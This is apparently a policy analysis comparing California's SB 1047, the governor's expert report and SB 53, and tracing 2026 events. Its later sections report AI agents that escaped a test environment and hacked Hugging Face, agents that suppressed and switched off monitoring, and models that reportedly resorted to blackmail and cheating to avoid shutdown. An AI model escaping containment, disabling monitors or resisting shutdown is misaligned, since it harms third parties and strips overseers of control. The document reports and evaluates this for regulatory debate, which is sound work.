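A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, whether outsiders check its work, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses in-house. The company chooses its own tests and thresholds. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

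The law therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable but lets companies decide what to promise. A company that commits to a specific test can break the law by skipping it, so cautious lawyers have reason to prefer vaguer wording. The law limits this vagueness only by requiring the framework to cover each listed subject.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put these in the model's system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

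Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From 2027, it will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

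SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have given a company 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights. Under SB 53, a company has to report such a theft only if it results in death or injury. Wiener's July text would have required a report of the theft itself. Companies must still report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception demonstrably raises catastrophic risk.

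### Whistleblowers, penalties and later changes

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and a monthly update on any investigation. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

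SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which closes the gap the working group had found in most whistleblower laws. A large developer that skips a test it promised now violates SB 53, so the general whistleblower law should protect any employee who reports it.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the company with $60 million in revenue would face no fine for failing to publish its report. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047's penalties could have reached $15 million for a first violation involving a $150 million model.

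SB 53 does not make developers pay for damage their models cause, though it leaves existing liability law in place. The legislature's opening findings partly reflect SB 1047's central duty, stating that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they impose no obligation.

SB 53 kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster, almost intact. The plan for it is due by 1 January 2027 if the legislature provides the money, which the state estimated at about $2.5 million. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, told the committee that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

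From 2027, the Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer. It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The working group had used both criteria to compare thresholds. The legislature would have to pass any change.

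### The three documents compared

| Point | SB 1047 | California Report | SB 53 | Main origin of SB 53's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Fit the threshold to the rule; use computing power as a first filter | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Operations from SB 1047; revenue test from Anthropic's proposal, then raised in bargaining |
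| Testing | Test for critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Disclose tests and safeguards; protect outside testers | Publish a framework, follow it and summarise results | Report, except that outside testers get no protection |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No recommendation | No duty | Wiener dropped the duty before the report; bargaining removed a disclosure rule |
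| Liability for harm | Damages for failing to take reasonable care | No liability rule | No new liability | Wiener dropped it before the report |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | More independent evaluation, without a compulsory yearly audit | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Bargaining removed audits planned for 2030 |
| Incidents | 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; public may report | Report; bargaining narrowed the definition |
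| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | SB 1047 and report; bargaining removed contractors |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent, then 30 percent, of training compute cost | No figure | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Bargaining |

The revenue threshold contradicts the report most directly. In July the committee's staff justified it by quoting the working group's doubts about relying on computing power. But the group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. CalChamber and two technology trade associations quoted that warning to Wiener in September and asked him to regulate a model's risk regardless of its developer's size.

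They had a point, and Newsom had made it himself when he vetoed SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same operation count but applied its main duties to fewer companies. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that another law may then be necessary. Wiener defended the threshold to the committee as a balance, since he did not want to burden a startup as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

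The other large omission is outside verification. SB 53 leaves out the legal protection for independent researchers that the working group had supported. By removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, Wiener also excluded the auditors and hired testers who might be the first to find a problem. The group had also wanted companies to disclose how people use their models after release, but the law doesn't require it.

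Some of what SB 53 dropped returned later. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### How lawmakers used the language of evidence

Newsom had demanded a law based on evidence, and SB 53's supporters said the bill met that demand. In July the committee's staff quoted the international safety report led by Bengio on the "evidence dilemma", which is that acting early may impose useless rules, while waiting may leave society unprepared. The staff wrote that Newsom had stressed this dilemma in his veto message, though he had never used the term.

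Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed more certainty than the experts had. In a statement in the Senate analysis, it wrote that the working group had emphasised "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm". A few pages later, the bill's sponsors quoted more of the same passage, including the group's phrase "unclear but growing evidence". In a press release, the office also repeated the group's mandate to produce an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", but the group had not produced one.

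The legislature's claims became weaker as the bill advanced. The July findings stated that "there is growing evidence" that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks if developers were careless. In the enacted version, this became "there is concern". Claiming less made the bill easier to accept, and a law that mostly requires disclosure needs less evidence to justify it.

The September committee analysis gives the fullest account of the evidence, but the account is uneven. In one example, MIT students used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic, and within an hour had four candidate pathogens and advice on obtaining them. The staff did not report how far the students would have got with a search engine, the comparison the working group had recommended. In another, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 potential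 chemical weapons. That result supports Newsom's concern about small, specialised models more than it supports SB 53, which covers only general-purpose models above the computing threshold.

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office described the California Report as "based on an empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models. It did not use the word "trajectory", as it had when Newsom appointed the group. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) began with a practical justification, writing that the law would help California monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. Industry Insider quoted him as writing that the state could then act quickly to protect "public safety, cybersecurity and national security".

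### Where scientists and companies stood

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 53 in a press release from Encode. Hinton called greater transparency "an important step", and Bengio pointed to recent evidence that AI systems can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid shutdown. Russell also supported the bill, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI registered in favour of it. All three men had called SB 1047 a bare minimum, so their support for a much weaker bill suggests they accepted it because they could not get a stronger one.

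Hinton, Bengio and colleagues may have preferred a different bill, SB 813. In a 2025 open letter, they called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet" and praised its "evidence-based framework". These supporters of early action were using the phrase that opponents had used against SB 1047.

Li gave SB 53 guarded approval. She, Chayes and Cuéllar wrote in the governor's signing release that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report, but they did not endorse its individual provisions. Stoica signed the Science article that July, but his signature was not an endorsement of the bill. No AI researchers, including LeCun, Ng and Stoica, spoke at the September hearing. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents name organisations, so they cannot show whether any of the three had changed his mind.

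Among AI companies, Anthropic was the clearest supporter. It told the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also feared that without a law, competition would push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, an argument the academics had made for SB 1047. Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards, so it had a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

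The committee lists OpenAI, Meta and Google as neither supporters nor opponents. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. "I can't speak for them," he answered. They may still have had objections, because a company can leave its trade association to object on its behalf. But their absence from the list of opponents spared Newsom the public opposition that OpenAI and Meta had mounted in 2024.

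The trade groups still objected, but mostly to details. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would drop their opposition if Wiener further amended the bill to allow 60 days to correct violations, make reporting deadlines more flexible and remove special whistleblower rules for AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the bill's $100 million figure had referred to a company's annual revenue, and Wiener had already raised it to $500 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two of SB 1047's loudest critics, are not among the registered opponents.

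### Did the experts settle the dispute?

The timing and content of the July rewrite are the best evidence that SB 53 drew on the experts' report. Before the report, Wiener's bill did not require safety frameworks or incident reports. Three weeks after it, the bill required both, and the sponsors could match each main duty to one of the report's recommendations. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, had also put her name to the view that a state may act before anyone has seen a catastrophe.

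But the group did not resolve the arguments about liability, shutdown or open-weight models, and SB 53 did not depend on resolving them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the law the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the centre's lobbying arm had co-sponsored. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) called it "pared-down". KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

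KQED's headline is slightly overstated. SB 53 kept the 15-day reporting deadline, the whistleblower rules and the confidential summaries, all of which the companies' trade groups disliked. But where the experts' advice conflicted with the September bargain, the final text usually followed the bargain. It weakened or omitted all three of the experts' suggestions for contractor protections, more independent evaluation and thresholds that officials could change.

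As a rough comparison, New York's legislature had approved a similar bill, the RAISE Act, by July 2025 without Newsom's expert group to guide it. That bill also required safety frameworks and incident reports, which were due within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. New York's legislators could have read the working group's March draft, so they were not wholly independent of it, but the resemblance suggests that these ideas would have been available to Wiener even without the group.

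The Senate was about as divided over SB 53, which drew on the experts' report, as it had been over SB 1047. Senators accepted SB 53's final text by 29 votes to 8, and had accepted SB 1047's by 30 to 9. In May they had voted unanimously for an earlier version of SB 53, a whistleblower bill without the duties later added based on the report. As in 2024, opposition in the Senate grew once the bill placed requirements on the largest companies. In the Assembly, SB 53 received about ten more votes than SB 1047 had.

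The report probably mattered most to Newsom, whose position changed the most. He had asked for advice based on science, and signing a bill presented as following that advice let him keep his promise to act without reversing his veto. Wiener also thanked the administration for helping to refine the text, so Newsom's own staff had helped soften the bill he signed.

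## How have the claims made in 2024 held up?

The supporters' warnings about risk have held up better than the opponents' dismissals, although no model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that SB 1047 described. Opponents were right that the science of testing was immature, and it still is. Forecasts of what the bill would do to companies, universities and open-weight models have not been tested directly, because SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53 did take effect, but it tests only some of these forecasts because it has no liability rule or ban on unsafe releases. By September 2026, Newsom himself wanted to know whether the state could require a "kill switch" for frontier models.

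### The risks that opponents called hypothetical

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and broke into Hugging Face, one of the three organisations that had asked Wiener to amend SB 1047 two years earlier. An agent is a model that acts on a computer by itself over many steps. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

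The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom was asking for new powers at the time, so he had reason to stress the danger. But OpenAI, which had reason to play it down, said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

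Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that "previous hypothetical risks" had become "serious, documented concerns". Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar, one of that report's co-leads, also worked on the new study.

An opponent who said in 2024 that nobody had documented such behaviour may have been right at the time. The claim that the state should wait for documentation before legislating looks weaker. California legislators who waited for the July attack could not introduce a bill until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, so their rules would take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

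The attack was an intrusion into another company's systems and did not meet SB 1047's definition of a critical harm. In their August 2024 letter, Bengio and colleagues had claimed only a "real possibility" of some catastrophic risks emerging "within years, rather than decades", and they were right about cyberattacks and loss of control.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cited "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". Such attempts don't show that a model gave anyone more help than a search engine could have, and Newsom did not say how far anyone got. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 warnings remain the better evidence, but they were forecasts and precautions.

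The July attack also shows a weakness in the argument that the law should regulate uses of models, not the models themselves. Nobody was using these models in the sense Ng had in mind, because they had no customers and no business had built a product on them. Only OpenAI could have taken precautions. Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting has the same weakness, since OpenAI had not deployed these models in any setting.

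### Was the veto a mistake "within a year"?

Bengio and colleagues predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake", and that this would become more evident "within a year", when more capable systems came out. By August 2025, when that year ended, the companies had issued their warnings about biology, and Newsom's experts had recommended several measures that resembled parts of the bill. But nothing had happened that would have forced a sceptic to change their mind. The attack on Hugging Face came eleven months after that August.

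Even now, the veto was a mistake only if SB 1047 would have done some good. If OpenAI's experimental models exceeded the bill's two thresholds, its provisions would have applied to the July attack as follows:

- The ban on unsafe releases would have made no difference, because it allowed a company to go on training and evaluating a dangerous model in-house.
- OpenAI would have had to be able to halt its agents, but the state alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A shutdown capability is useless until somebody notices that he needs it.
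- A yearly audit might have exposed weak containment, provided that the auditor looked at the right environment at the right time.
- The company would have had 72 hours to report the incident, and the attorney general could have demanded its full safety protocol.
- If the company had neglected reasonable care, the attorney general could have sought a court order before anybody suffered harm.

The bill would therefore have made carelessness more expensive and given the state better information. No one knows whether OpenAI would have contained its agents better as a result, but supporters who cite the attack as proof that the veto was wrong assume that it would have.

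### Testing

The UC signatories had objected to the "unscientific nature" of capability assessment, and much of what has happened since supports them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or try to restrain a model by giving it written instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press reported that California used both admissions in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

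A monitor that is usually right may still be inadequate. Suppose it catches 99 of every 100 forbidden actions and a large group of agents attempts 5,000 in a week. Fifty get through, and any one of them may be enough to steal a password.

Opponents had concluded that because testing was immature, the state should not yet impose duties based on tests. But in July 2026 the experiments themselves caused the harm. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes the safeguards of its public models while it trains and experiments with new ones. Testers have a good reason to do this, since they cannot find out the most a model can do while its safeguards are on, but it means a model may be at its most dangerous before release. A rule about how securely a company must contain a model under test does not require scientists to agree on what a test score means.

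### Would companies leave, and would open models dry up?

Bengio and colleagues had thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to leave California over safety tests, and the figures for 2026 are consistent with that. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that California had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital that year, about 90 percent of the national total. The newspaper also wrote that this was three times as much as all other states combined, which would make the share nearer 75 percent, so one of the figures must be wrong. California received most of the funding by either figure. Half the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total is weaker evidence about the small companies, for which opponents had feared most.

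Newsom wrote in his September 2026 order that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in California, the same number he gave in his veto message two years earlier. The match may mean that few companies left, or that his staff reused an old figure.

Investors made these commitments after Newsom had signed SB 53, so they were evidently willing to fund companies that must publish safety frameworks and risk fines of up to $1 million. This doesn't show whether they would have accepted SB 1047, since a company can easily afford a $1 million fine and still worry about paying for the damage from a cyberattack that a stranger carried out with its model.

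The forecast that companies would stop publishing weights depended even more on liability, which SB 53 does not create. The number of models published since 2024 therefore cannot refute the forecast, and a decline could not confirm it either, because companies may withhold weights for commercial reasons. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, but these also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Testing the forecast would require a state to make developers liable for damage done with their published models.

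### Newsom's small models

Newsom's claim that small, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones has been tested the least. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a leading company's experimental models, the kind that a law based on size would target. In his September 2026 order, Newsom asked for proposals to place independent inspectors inside "large frontier developers", a category that SB 53 defines by computing power and revenue.

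The governor may still be right that small models can be dangerous, since a drug-design system has proposed chemical weapons. SB 53 does not require developers below its computing threshold to report incidents, and journalists and auditors pay them less attention, so California could easily miss a dangerous small model. The state has never collected the evidence needed to settle the question.

### SB 53's first year

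In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had posted contact details on its website but had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In February, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law. The public still has no official count of incidents, because the office's first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

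The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the reporting rule. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company might still have to report such an attack under the law's rule on deception, but Newsom's request for a wider definition suggests that the existing one does not clearly cover the attack. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) gives the attack as an example of what the new wording should include.

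California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta would have to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. He also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits that he attributes to them.

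Bonta probably used the older laws because SB 53 mainly penalises a company for failing to publish, report or keep its promises. His suit alleges that OpenAI behaved dangerously, which SB 53 does not in itself forbid. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit gives each side of the 2024 debate some support. Opponents can say that the state did not need SB 1047 to take a careless developer to court, while supporters can point to how little the state knew. Johnson reported that Bonta alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

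Employees who know more may hesitate to speak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, December 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed the group of people SB 53 protects.

The other threat to SB 53 has come from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order meant to discourage state regulation and set a uniform national policy. Newsom's office replied the same day with a release titled *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025). Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order; Congress would have to override it or a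 court would have to strike it down. In November 2026 California was still enforcing SB 53 and planning to strengthen it.

The companies are still pursuing the federal route. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation.

### SB 813 and the letter for it

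On 17 April 2025, all four people who wrote the professors' letter joined 17 others in signing a letter that supported a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom (2025), an AI policy nonprofit, published the new letter. The other signatories included Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University. The signatories acknowledged that they might disagree about other policies.

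The version of SB 813 they praised would have had the attorney general accredit private expert bodies to write safety standards and assess AI models against them. Developers who chose to take part would have received "certain legal protections".

This was a large change from 2024, when Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell told Newsom that the state "can't simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments". They could reply that under SB 813 companies chose only whether to join, and outsiders wrote the standards. But the companies most likely to fail an assessment have the most reason not to join. The incentive meant to bring them in is legal protection, which makes it harder for victims to recover damages.

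In the letter, the signatories used "evidence-based framework" to praise a method by which experts could revise standards as they learned more. The opponents of SB 1047 had meant that the state should have proof of danger before it acted. Nobody had yet tried the signatories' method on frontier models, so its effectiveness was a matter of judgement.

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", she said, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

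Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Under SB 813, assessors can apply for a state credential as "independent verification organizations", and an audit can help a company limit its liability for harm. The Government Operations Agency now sets the criteria, and Newsom has given it until 1 May 2027 to publish them. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

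McNerney said that SB 813 put into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts, according to La Nación's *Las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*. This is fair, since the working group had asked for more independent evaluation, but developers can still avoid such evaluation if they don't want it.

### Newsom's second group of experts

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to propose stronger rules within two months, with advice from national experts. The agency consulted four: Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies technology governance; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. It published its recommendations on 18 November 2026. The table compares them with the bill Newsom vetoed, using the governor's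 release and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own protocol | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
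| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours, against 15 days under SB 53 |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to halt copies they control | Developers must show that they can shut models down, and the state may order it in an emergency |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Add contractors and former employees to those SB 53 protects |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | The state may cap it, and developers disclose the computing they use for it |

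On nearly every subject, the recommendations are stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. They are not law, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide on any bill based on them. They also revive a question from 2024 about open-weight models. A duty to demonstrate a working shutdown would rule out open-weight releases unless the legislature limited the duty to copies the developer controls, as Wiener did in SB 1047.

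The agency also considered auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the AI labs because they want to be invited back. The agency suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state might fund CalCompute with a surcharge on auditing fees.

Newsom's change of position weakens two common explanations of his veto. Some observers had attributed the veto to his presidential hopes, but in 2026 CalMatters still expected him to run, and he was promoting the recommendations in Washington. Others had attributed it to the state's dependence on technology money, but that dependence had grown, since the Los Angeles Times credits AI investment with helping to turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. The July attack and the public alarm that followed are a simpler explanation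 for the change.

### Where the scientists stand

Hinton, Bengio and Russell have supported each Californian attempt at an AI safety law since 2024, including two that required much less of companies than SB 1047. They therefore seem less committed to one particular design than their critics thought.

Li's position changed more, but neither the California Report nor her guarded approval of SB 53 shows that she would now accept liability for misuse or a shutdown requirement. She was not among the four experts the state consulted in 2026, so the new emergency shutdown proposal does not have her endorsement.

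LeCun and Ng have made no comparable move in California's lawmaking. Neither signed the letter for SB 813 or appears among the writers and advisers of *Trust but Verify*. This is weak evidence of what they now think about the incidents of 2026, because a researcher who believes that the state should regulate uses of AI has little reason to help it write rules for models.

Some of the policy experts have gone to work for AI companies. Cuéllar joined Anthropic after finishing his part of *Trust but Verify*. Dean Ball, a policy writer who disliked SB 1047, was an adviser on the same study and now works for OpenAI. A third contributor, Michael Chen, went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclosed all three moves.
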